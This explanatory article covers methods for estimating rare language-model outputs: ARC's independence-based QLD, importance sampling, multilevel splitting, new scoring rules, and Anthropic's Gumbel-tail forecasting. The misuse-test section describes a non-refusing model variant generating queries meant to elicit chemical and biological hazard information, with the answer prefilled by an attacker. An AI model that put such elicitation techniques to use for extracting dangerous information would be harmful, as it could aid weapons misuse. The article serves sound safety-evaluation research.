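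ARC labelled this method a simple baseline. Its serious attempt at activation extrapolation grew out of earlier work that failed. Hilton said the team had modelled the logits as Gaussian and found that the tails did not match the body of the distribution. The useful part of that work was dividing the logits into two pieces, which does not require a Gaussian distribution.

### The presumption of independence

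Dividing the logits helps only if the tester has a way to combine the pieces. ARC uses a principle from its earlier theoretical work, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). The principle is that if you have estimates of the probabilities of two events, A and B, but know nothing about how they are related, the best guess for the probability of both is Pr[A] × Pr[B].

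The main example is twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², and there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. For N = 1,000,000, this gives about 5,200 pairs, which is within a factor of 1.6 of the actual number, 8,169, even though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

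The presumption of independence is only a default, and new information can overturn it. The same argument predicts about 5,200 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. For twin primes, the known connections between the two events change the estimate by only about 30%. Christiano and colleagues point out that the calculated probability reflects only the uncertainty from chance, not the possibility that someone will later notice a connection. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) includes this condition when it restates the principle, making independence the default "unless there is an argument to the contrary".

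The principle is attractive for rare outputs because it can give a probability without any examples of them. Christiano and colleagues use it to justify treating SHA-256 codes as random. If the inputs to each of the function's internal operations are independent, essentially every intermediate value is uniformly random, and so is the final code. A random input then produces a string of 256 zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

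### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the presumption of independence to a language model's final activations, the vector of 512 numbers that the model multiplies by a matrix to get the logits. Each target token has a region S of this 512-dimensional space in which its logit is the highest. Estimating p means estimating how often the vector falls in S.

The method first runs the model on n random inputs and records the vectors. It then whitens them, changing the coordinates so that each has an average of zero and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated. For example, if a vector has only two numbers and the second is the first plus independent noise, whitening could keep the first number and replace the second with the difference between them, rescaled to have a variance of 1. In whitened coordinates, the parts of a vector along any two perpendicular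 directions are uncorrelated.

Next, QLD chooses a direction for the target token and splits each whitened vector u into a + b, where a is the one-dimensional part along that direction and b is the remaining 511-dimensional part. It then combines the a from each sample with the b from every sample, which turns n real vectors into n² synthetic ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that fall in S. Hilton illustrated the idea with a red triangle and a blue circle. Someone who has seen only these two, and assumes that colour and shape are independent, can infer that blue triangles and red circles also occur.

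With n = 65,536 there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but QLD doesn't have to check them one by one. The region S is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so for any given b, the values of a that put the vector in S form a single interval. QLD calculates the ends of this interval for each b and, if the values of a are already sorted, can count those inside it with a few dozen comparisons. Almost all of the compute goes into running the model on the n inputs. These runs don't depend on the target token, so QLD can reuse the activations for every target, whereas ITGIS and MHIS have to start a new search for each one.

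### Why the split should be even

The gain from recombination depends on how the event's improbability is divided between the two parts. In the simplest case, the event occurs when a meets one condition, with probability α, and b meets another, with probability β. If the parts are independent, p = αβ. QLD returns a positive estimate if at least one of its n samples has a suitable a and at least one, usually a different one, has a suitable b. This requires n to be at least about the larger of 1/α and 1/β.

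For a given p, the larger of these two numbers is smallest when α = β = √p, and then n has to be about 1/√p, or p^(−1/2). If one part does all the work, so that α = p and β = 1, then n has to be about 1/p, as in naive sampling. For p = 10⁻⁸ and 65,536 samples, the difference is large:

| Chance of a suitable a | Chance of a suitable b | Expected samples with a suitable a | Expected samples with a suitable b | Chance of a positive estimate |
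|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 6.6 | 6.6 | 99.7% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 0.66 | 66 | 48% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 0.066 | 655 | 6.3% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 0.00066 | 65,536 | 0.066% |

With the even split in the top row, about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations are hits, which gives the correct estimate of 10⁻⁸. These hits aren't independent, because they all come from the same six or seven values of a and of b. The relative error is therefore about 57%, compared with about 15% for 43 independent hits. At p = 10⁻⁹, the rare end of the benchmark, an even split would leave about two suitable values each of a and b, and QLD would return zero about a quarter of the time.

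The direction determines how even the split is. A random direction would have almost no connection with the target token, so whether the model outputs the target would depend almost entirely on b. Wu and Hilton tried several candidates and chose the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target. If whitened activations followed a bell curve in every direction, this vector would be the most likely one in S.

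This direction may not give an even split. If the target had only one rival token, S would be everything on one side of a flat boundary. The shortest vector in S would be perpendicular to that boundary, so the event would depend on a alone, and QLD would do no better than naive sampling. In the benchmark, the target has 48,261 rivals, and b affects the score of the strongest one. The contribution of b, and therefore the benefit of QLD, probably varies from one target to another.

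QLD could also split the vector into more than two parts. With k parts, n samples give nᵏ combinations, so an equal three-way split would need only about 1,000 samples for p = 10⁻⁹. But each further part requires another independence assumption. Wu's practical reason for stopping at two parts, one of them one-dimensional, is that the sorting shortcut depends on it. Wu and Hilton also tried replacing one of the two parts with a fitted bell curve, which can give a positive estimate even when no combination comes close to S. This version did worse than the standard one.

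### Uncorrelated parts may not be independent

Whitening guarantees that a and b are uncorrelated, but QLD requires the much stronger condition that they are independent. Parulekar and Liu identify this as the method's main weakness. The two conditions are equivalent if the activations jointly follow a normal distribution, but real activations do not. They contain outliers in a few dimensions whose scale is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and this structure can survive whitening.

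Suppose that a and b are each usually close to zero, but each has an extreme positive value on one input in 10,000 and an equally extreme negative value on another one in 10,000. The event occurs when both are extreme and positive. If a and b are never extreme on the same input, they are uncorrelated and the event never occurs, but QLD combines extreme values from different inputs and estimates a probability of 10⁻⁸. If a and b are always extreme on the same inputs, with independent signs, they are still uncorrelated, but the event occurs on one input in 20,000. QLD's estimate is still 10⁻⁸, which is 5,000 times too low. More samples do not fix either error, because QLD converges to the probability the event would have if a and b were independent.

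Theory alone therefore can't tell us whether QLD will overestimate or underestimate. On ARC's tasks, Parulekar and Liu found mainly overestimates, with the strongest bias for the rarest targets. One likely cause is that recombination creates vectors that no real input could produce. In the icl distribution, for example, the last letter of the input largely determines which words the model is likely to output. Its activations probably form separate groups for different letters, and QLD may combine the a from an input ending in V with the b from an input ending in K. Parulekar and Liu think all such methods are fundamentally limited because they can use activations that no text could produce. This includes their own method, which samples from a fitted distribution of activations instead of recombining observed ones.

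QLD also uses very little of the model's internals. A listener at Hilton's talk asked how the method was white-box when it seemed to use only the logits. Hilton replied that the distinction was somewhat arbitrary, since the importance sampling methods use gradients, and that the methods ARC hopes to develop would use the intermediate layers much more. Wu and Hilton had already tried to track the distribution of activations layer by layer, using means and covariances. These estimates did poorly because the activations were so far from normally distributed, especially when the inputs could take only a few values.

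## Which estimators win on ARC's tasks, and how much depends on the scoring rule?

In Wu and Hilton's results, importance sampling beats activation extrapolation in almost every setting. The table gives each method's average Itakura–Saito loss (lower is better) over the eight input distributions, after the fitted correction. The constant guess represents naive sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
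|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

One of the two importance sampling methods has the lowest loss in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. The exception is the spanish distribution on the one-layer model, where QLD wins.

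The losses are easier to judge as error factors. The constant guess gets a loss of about 2.5, which is what a method would get by overestimating every token's probability by a factor of 32 or underestimating it by a factor of 5. For MHIS on the four-layer model, the equivalent factors are about 11 and 4. So even the best methods are often wrong by a large factor, but because the targets span a factor of 10,000, an estimate with a tenfold error still carries some information.

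ITGIS does best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the other two. Between one layer and four, ITGIS's lead over the constant guess shrinks from 1.12 to 0.70 and QLD's from 0.79 to 0.46, while MHIS's grows from 0.94 to 1.14. ITGIS may decline because deeper models respond more to combinations of tokens, which its proposal distribution cannot represent, but this is a guess from only three models.

Wu and Hilton also found that QLD's accuracy levels off with more samples, which suggests that its independence assumption is the main problem. Parulekar and Liu found a bug in ARC's public code that wrongly rejected some valid candidates in the search for the shortest vector that produces the target. They report that QLD does better with the bug fixed, so its losses in the table are probably somewhat too high.

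### What the fitted correction hides

All these scores are calculated after the correction a·xᶜ + b, which relies on reference probabilities that a real tester would not have. The correction also hides failures. When ITGIS or MHIS finds no positive example and returns zero, the correction replaces the zero with b, a value that suits the other tokens in the set, so a failed search is penalized little more than a reasonable guess.

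The correction helps QLD in a different way, by removing systematic bias. If a method overestimated every token's probability by a factor of exactly 500, the fit would set a to 1/500 and the method would get a perfect score. The corrected loss therefore measures how useful a method's output is to someone who already knows the probabilities of similar tokens. A tester without that knowledge has to use the raw estimate, and the corrected loss doesn't measure that estimate's error.

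### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu propose a different loss that can score raw estimates, including zeros. They call it the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. With p for the true probability and p-hat for the estimate, the basic version for one token is

L = p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p-hat.

The integral adds up the distance from the truth at every value of t between p and p-hat, with more weight on values near zero. It runs over smaller values of t for an underestimate than for an overestimate, so raising α penalizes underestimates relatively more. The factor in front of the integral makes the loss from a tenfold error about the same for a common token as for a rare one. The loss is a proper scoring rule for any positive α.

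If ε is zero, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Setting α to 1.5 makes the loss symmetric, so overestimating and underestimating by a factor of k both give a loss of 2√k + 2/√k − 4. This is 2.96 for a tenfold error and 59.3 for a thousandfold error.

The constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu prove that ε barely changes the scores of positive estimates if it is small enough relative to the rarest target's probability. In their main comparisons, they use 3.5 × 10⁻¹² for α = 1.5 and 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ for α = 2.

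For zero estimates, however, ε largely determines the score. At α = 1.5, the loss for a zero is about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. At α = 2, the losses are about 3,000 and 30 million, almost the same as the Itakura–Saito loss for an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³. The SPB loss therefore also has a floor, which is hundreds or thousands of times below the rarest target but has the advantage of being the same for every method. Still, a tester whose search found nothing would be unlikely to report 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, and could decide beforehand to report something like 10⁻⁸ instead.

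Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude to check how much it matters. Their main conclusions about QLD and their own method held across almost the whole range. The two search methods' losses fell steeply as ε grew, and their ranking relative to the other methods changed at the largest values.

### Multilevel splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu add Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS) to the comparison. Multilevel splitting is a technique from statistical physics that breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. Suppose an event happens when some score reaches zero, and scores almost never get that high. A tester can first estimate how often the score reaches a modest threshold, then how often it reaches a higher one given that it has reached the first, and so on up to zero. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the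 event.

To get from one threshold to the next, the method makes small changes to the cases that have already reached the first. This is awkward with text, because changing even one token can be a big jump. GA-AMLS therefore changes the model's final activations, which are continuous. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, record the 512 final activations for each, and whiten them.
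2. Choose a probability distribution, called the prior, to stand for the whitened activations. GA-AMLS treats the 512 coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution.
3. Start with 2,000 of the recorded activation vectors. Score each by subtracting the highest logit of any other token from the target's logit, so that the target event corresponds to a score above zero.
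4. Set a threshold at the 60th percentile of the scores and discard everything below it. Copy the remaining 40% at random until there are 2,000 vectors again, and multiply the running estimate by 0.4.
5. Move each vector through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the threshold.
6. Repeat from step 4 until the threshold reaches zero.

Since 0.4²⁰ is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, estimating a probability near 10⁻⁸ takes about 20 rounds. The random steps are necessary because copying alone would soon leave 2,000 duplicates of a few vectors. Each step combines random noise with a pull towards values that are likely under the prior, and an acceptance rule like the one in MHIS keeps the vectors consistent with the prior. This pull, which is the gradient in the method's name, keeps the activations typical while the rising threshold moves them towards the target.

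### The prior supplies the tail

GA-AMLS estimates how often the model would output the target if activations followed the prior. The 65,536 recorded activations contain very little information about events with a probability of 10⁻⁹, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the prior's tails.

In a small test on the two-layer model, with 12 tokens from each of three input distributions, Parulekar and Liu show how heavily the estimates can depend on the prior. For hex, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a normal prior. That fell to six with a Student-t prior with ten degrees of freedom, one with five, and none with three. The one failure at five degrees of freedom also disappeared with a prior that lets many coordinates be extreme at the same time. Heavier tails hardly changed the results for colon and english. A tester who didn't know the true probabilities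 would have had no direct way to tell that hex needed heavier tails.

Parulekar and Liu chose the prior using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ from the four development distributions. Ordinary sampling can measure probabilities in that range, so a real tester could choose a prior the same way. But a prior that works at 10⁻⁴ may not work at 10⁻⁹.

Running GA-AMLS again doesn't reveal this kind of error. Parulekar and Liu ran it five times on each of 264 targets, and the five estimates usually agreed to within about 25%. The errors varied far more from one token to another, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the model and distribution. The random steps also seemed to explore the activations adequately, even in runs whose estimates were far too low. That leaves the prior as the most likely cause of the large errors.

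### The ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu then scored raw estimates from all four methods on ARC's tasks. These are the average SPB losses:

| Model and scoring rule | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47.0 | 27.6 |
| 1 layer, α = 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.87 | 670 |
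| 2 layers, α = 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers, α = 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When the scoring rule penalizes underestimates and overestimates about equally (α = 1.5), GA-AMLS leads on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties with QLD on the two-layer one. The tie is mostly due to the hex distribution, where GA-AMLS has a loss of 273 and QLD has a loss of 66. GA-AMLS beats QLD on six of the other seven distributions for that model. When the rule penalizes underestimates more (α = 2), QLD beats GA-AMLS in all 24 combinations of model and distribution.

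This is because the two methods make different errors. QLD mostly overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some are far too low. At α = 2, a near-zero estimate for a token with a true probability of 10⁻⁶ has a loss of about 3 million, enough to add 12,000 to the average over 250 tokens. QLD can also underestimate badly. Its average loss for hex on the two-layer model is about 14,600, which is only possible if at least one estimate was more than 14,000 times too low.

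Both importance sampling methods do much worse than under ARC's scoring. At α = 1.5, they come first in only one of the 24 combinations (ITGIS on icl with the two-layer model), and at α = 2 neither ever comes first.

### A constant guess would beat them all

Parulekar and Liu compare only the four estimators, but a constant guess is a useful baseline. Guessing 10⁻⁷, the middle of the benchmark's range on a logarithmic scale, for every token would give an average loss of about 4.6 at α = 1.5, based on the spread of targets they report for the one-layer model. The lowest loss GA-AMLS gets in any of the 24 combinations is 6.24.

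The table therefore doesn't show that GA-AMLS gives good estimates. An average loss of 17.3 is what a method would get if it were wrong by a factor of about 110 on every token. QLD's 67.3 corresponds to a factor of about 1,300. GA-AMLS may still be useful, because it may be closer than the constant guess on a typical token and lose because of a few very large errors. The constant guess relies on knowing the range of the targets, which guarantees that it is never wrong by more than a factor of about 100.

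The same check weakens QLD's win at α = 2 even more. Answering 10⁻⁵, the top of the range, for every token would give an average loss of about 4. QLD's loss is between 4 and 6 in 13 of the 24 combinations, lower in two and higher in the other nine. Much of its advantage under this rule therefore comes from the light penalty for large overestimates. A tester could also rule out QLD's most extreme overestimates without any extra inputs. If none of the 65,536 inputs that QLD uses produced the target, the probability is almost certainly below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

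Parulekar and Liu suggest raising α further, to between 3 and 6, for a "catastrophic-risk audit". When α is above 2, the loss for an overestimate is capped. At α = 4 the cap is 1/6, while underestimating by a factor of 2 gives a loss of 0.83. A method that answered "100%" for every token would then beat any estimator that was often a little too low. The loss is still proper, so forecasters do best in expectation by reporting what they believe, but when it is used to rank noisy estimators, it mostly favors those that err on the high side.

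### Rare targets and noisy reference values

GA-AMLS's advantage is largest for the rarest tokens, where the reference probabilities are least reliable. Parulekar and Liu therefore grouped the targets by how often they occurred in the 4.3 billion reference runs. These are the losses at α = 1.5:

| Occurrences in reference runs | 1 layer: QLD | 1 layer: GA-AMLS | 2 layers: QLD | 2 layers: GA-AMLS | 4 layers: QLD | 4 layers: GA-AMLS |
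|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 139 | 18.2 | 108 | 18.5 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| 20 to 49 | 96.1 | 18.6 | 76.0 | 17.4 | 71.6 | 16.2 |
| 50 to 199 | 72.8 | 16.2 | 50.6 | 20.7 | 44.7 | 12.3 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 34.3 | 20.7 | 36.1 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 20.5 |
| 2,000 or more | 14.4 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 89.2 | 9.9 | 30.7 |

GA-AMLS still wins clearly on all three models for tokens with 50 to 199 occurrences, where the reference values have a relative standard error of at most about 14%, so noise in those values cannot explain the whole pattern. QLD wins on the two-layer and four-layer models for the most common targets, with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The overall ranking at α = 1.5 therefore depends partly on how many rare tokens the benchmark includes. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model.

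The SPB loss has another setting, γ, that gives rarer events more weight. It multiplies each token's loss by p^(−γ), so at γ = 1 an event that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much. With α = 1.5 and γ set to 1 or 2, GA-AMLS still beat QLD even without the noisiest targets. With α = 2, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed QLD's lead but did not reverse it.

### GA-AMLS uses far more computation

GA-AMLS starts from the same 65,536 model runs as QLD, but then repeats the last step of the model's computation tens of millions of times for each target. Parulekar and Liu report that GA-AMLS takes a median of 408 seconds per estimate on the two-layer model, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.33 for QLD. They also report that it uses 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations as QLD, which works out to about 40 times as many as MHIS.

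This makes the comparison with search less favourable to GA-AMLS than the losses suggest. With 40 times as many steps, MHIS would probably find positive examples for more targets and return fewer zeros.

Judging by the operation counts for ITGIS, one GA-AMLS estimate on the two-layer model takes about as much arithmetic as eight million ordinary model runs. That is roughly 1/500 of the arithmetic in the 4.3 billion reference runs used for brute force. But the reference runs give the probabilities of every token at once, while GA-AMLS has to start again for each one. Estimating all 250 or so targets for one input distribution would therefore take about half as much arithmetic as the reference runs. GA-AMLS should compare better with brute force on larger models, because the step it repeats doesn't take more arithmetic as a model gains layers.

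### Does search still win?

Wu and Hilton's result supports the claim that the search methods' outputs carry the most information about the true probabilities once every method is recalibrated with known answers. This is narrower than the claim that search is the best way to estimate rare probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's new results don't contradict the narrower claim, because their loss tables contain only uncorrected estimates. For the same reason, they leave open whether GA-AMLS would beat MHIS after the same recalibration.

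In the new results, ITGIS and MHIS frequently found no inputs that produce the rarest targets, leaving estimates of zero that a tester can't recalibrate. Every target came up at least five times in the reference runs, so such inputs exist, and a zero on these tasks is always a failure of the search. How much this should count against the two methods depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalizes a zero. ARC's correction penalizes it lightly, while the SPB loss with a tiny ε penalizes it severely. A tester would probably want something in between, such as a floor chosen before the test.

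The choice of targets also favours methods that never return zero, because none of the target tokens has a true probability of zero. GA-AMLS can return a positive estimate even for a token that no input produces. Its prior gives some probability to every region of activation space, including any activations that would produce the token but that no input leads to. Parulekar and Liu try to limit this problem by basing the prior on activations from real inputs. They recommend treating the estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with checks on actual inputs, not as guarantees.

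Liu and colleagues apply splitting to partly written responses instead of activations, in a method called Weighted Ensemble. At set points during generation, it sorts the unfinished responses into groups, makes more copies of those in rare but promising groups, and drops some of the others. Each group keeps its total weight, so if a group with a weight of 0.01 grows to 50 copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.0002. The final estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that show the target event. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups.

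Because the original model generates every token, Weighted Ensemble counts only activations that some text could produce. It also needs no prior, since the model's sampling supplies the probabilities. But if none of the copies reaches the target event, it returns zero, as a failed search does.

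## How does Anthropic's 2025 method forecast rare behaviours from small evaluations?

Jones and colleagues run a model on 100 to 1,000 ordinary queries, measure how close each query comes to producing the behaviour, and extrapolate the trend among the closest ones to tens of thousands of queries. The method can give a positive forecast even when no evaluation query has caused a failure, whereas a search that finds no failures gives an estimate of zero. It doesn't require a search for failures or access to the model's internal activations.

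### A probability for every query

An ordinary evaluation checks one response per query. If 1,000 queries produce no failures, the tester can't tell which of them were more likely to produce one. Jones and colleagues replace this yes-or-no result with the query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour. One query might produce the behaviour once in a billion responses and another once in a thousand, but a tester who sampled each once would almost certainly see two harmless responses.

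The method forecasts Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Q(100) is the top-1% value, for example, and Q(1,000,000) is the value that only one query in a million reaches. An evaluation with m queries gives direct estimates of Q(n) up to about n = m, and the forecast has to supply the rest. Jones and colleagues use it to predict three kinds of risk in a deployment of n queries:

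- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. The forecast is simply Q(n).
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ. If the forecast reaches τ at n′ queries, the frequency is 1/n′.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) for queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The forecast comes from simulated deployments, which take most of their elicitation probabilities from the evaluation and those of the rarest one in m queries from the extrapolation.

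Behaviour frequency is the measure closest to what Wu and Hilton estimate, because their argmax decoding makes every elicitation probability either zero or one. Unlike aggregate risk, behaviour frequency ignores queries that produce the behaviour only occasionally.

### Fitting the line

The extrapolation works with a transformed elicitation probability, the score

ψ = −log(−log p),

where p is the elicitation probability of a single query and the logarithms are natural. Higher probabilities give higher scores. A probability of 10⁻⁴ gives −2.22, 10⁻³ gives −1.93 and 0.5 gives 0.37. The score can be any real number, and every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast can never exceed 100%.

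Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. They find a and b by ordinary least squares, using only the ten highest scores in the evaluation.

Plotting these ten points requires an estimate of S for each. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, an independent study of the method, infer from a published plot that Jones and colleagues used i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest score. With 1,000 queries, the estimate is one in 1,001 for the highest score and about one in 100 for the tenth highest. The line is therefore fitted to points that span only a factor of ten in rarity, however many queries the tester runs.

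The formula for the forecast follows from the definition of Q(n). Write Q_ψ(n) for the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q_ψ(n)) = 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives

−log n = a·Q_ψ(n) + b, and so Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print log n − b instead of log n + b. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because it doesn't follow from the preceding line of their derivation and would give absurd forecasts, as the example below shows. Schwarzer and Niekum give the formula with the correct sign.

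Undoing the two logarithms turns the score back into a probability, Q(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))). This is the same as

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. This is the power law Jones and colleagues describe, and it applies to the logarithm of the elicitation probability rather than the probability itself.

### An invented case

Suppose an evaluation with 1,000 queries gives a top-1% value of 10⁻⁴ and a top-0.1% value of 10⁻³. No query is likely to produce the behaviour if the model answers it once. For simplicity, the line here goes through these two points instead of being fitted to ten.

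Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 changes the exponent from −4 to −3, which multiplies −log Q(n) by 0.75. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75 again.

| Queries n | Exponent of Q(n) | Score | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | −2.22 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | −3 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | −1.36 | 0.02 |
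| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | −1.07 | 0.05 |

If the probability Q(n) itself followed a power law, it would grow tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries. It would reach 100% at a million queries and an impossible 1,000% at ten million.

The coefficients here are a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give about 97% at n = 100, where the measured value is 0.01%.

The same line gives very different estimates for the other two risks. Only about one query in 100 billion has an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more. But if the line also holds for the most extreme queries, the top 1% of queries alone contribute 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ to the chance that a random query produces the behaviour. The aggregate risk is then at least 42% for 100,000 queries and over 99% for a million, even though the worst of the 100,000 probably produces the behaviour only about 2% of the time.

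### Why the highest scores might follow a line

Jones and colleagues justify the line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three types. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding x is

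S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε for small ε. So S(x) ≈ e^(−(x−μ)/β), and log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line. This is why they call it the Gumbel-tail method.

The theory doesn't determine which of the three types applies to elicitation scores, so Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. Taking the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, in which more queries correspond to more steps, so they suggest that the worst query's log-probability may follow a similar law. They present this as intuition, and it is little more than that, because the analogy doesn't explain why drawing random queries should resemble gradient descent on a training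 loss.

They add that the scores need not follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as their maximum tends towards one. This condition does not guarantee that a straight-line forecast will be accurate. The maximum of normally distributed scores also tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the normal tail probability is curved. One draw in 100 from a standard normal distribution exceeds 2.33 and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A line through those two points predicts that one in a million exceeds 5.38, while the real figure is 4.75. Schwarzer and Niekum list a log-linear tail as a separate assumption for this reason. They also assume that the evaluation includes the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment, and they found real user prompts for which the forecasts were too low on every model they tried.

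So the case for the line is mainly empirical, and it depends on how well the forecasts did in tests.

### The misuse tests

The largest set of tests covers 19 hazardous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out dangerous information. Jones and colleagues removed any query that already contained the key word of the answer. They then measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both (the versions before training as assistants).

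In most of these tests, the behaviour is one fixed sentence that contains the dangerous information. Calculating the model's probability for a known sentence takes a single run, whereas sampling enough responses to measure a small probability takes far more computation. Angell and colleagues criticise the fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model can give the same information in many other words. The probability of one sentence can therefore be far below the probability of a harmful answer. For behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues use only the probability of the key word, given the words before it in the sentence. This produces larger probabilities, but it represents a case where an attacker can write the beginning of the model's response.

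Jones and colleagues compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all m scores using their mean and standard deviation and estimates the rare values from that curve. (If the scores are normal, −log p is log-normal.) They divided the queries into evaluation and deployment sets, made forecasts from the first and checked them against the second. Unless marked otherwise, the table gives average log errors, which measure the distance between forecast and truth in powers of ten. The worst-query figures for single evaluation sizes are averages over deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

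| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, 100 evaluation queries | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| Worst-query risk, 1,000 evaluation queries | 1.34 | 2.33 |
| Worst-query risk, all sizes | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, 100 evaluation queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Behaviour frequency, 1,000 evaluation queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
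| Aggregate risk, 1,000 evaluation queries | 1.29 | 2.52 |

A log error of 1.67 is a factor of about 47, and 2.37 is a factor of about 235. The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better, but its worst-query forecasts are still rough. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the 72% and the average log error of 1.67 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average. Their online summary gives a higher figure, 86% within a factor of ten, but that is for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

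More evaluation queries help the Gumbel-tail method much more than the baseline. With only 100 queries, the ten highest scores are the top 10%, which is not very extreme, and the baseline does slightly better in forecasts for 10,000 queries (2.10 against 2.15). The figures for the longest forecasts come from fewer tests, because a pool of 100,000 queries has room for nine separate deployments of 10,000 queries but only one of 90,000.

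For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing from the same pool with replacement. The error of the Gumbel-tail forecasts rose only from 1.14 at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000. But the simulated deployments can't include any query worse than the worst of the original 100,000, so the larger ones are a weak test of forecasts at that scale. Jones and colleagues note that this limit makes the measured risk slightly too low.

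### A bias towards overestimates

Each of the n deployment queries has a 1/n chance of reaching Q(n), so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63%. A tester who knew Q(n) exactly would therefore underestimate the worst-query risk in about 63% of deployments, rather than the half that Jones and colleagues say to expect from an unbiased method. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated it in 34%, which means its forecasts of Q(n) tend to be too high.

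Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this to how the method plots the ten scores. It plots the highest of 1,000 scores at one in 1,001, which is the average fraction of queries that would score higher. But the line uses the logarithm of this fraction, and the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of the average. On the logarithmic scale, the highest score is typically as rare as one in about 1,780, while the tenth highest is only about 5% rarer than its plotted position. The fit therefore treats the highest score as more common than it usually is, which makes scores appear to rise too quickly with n.

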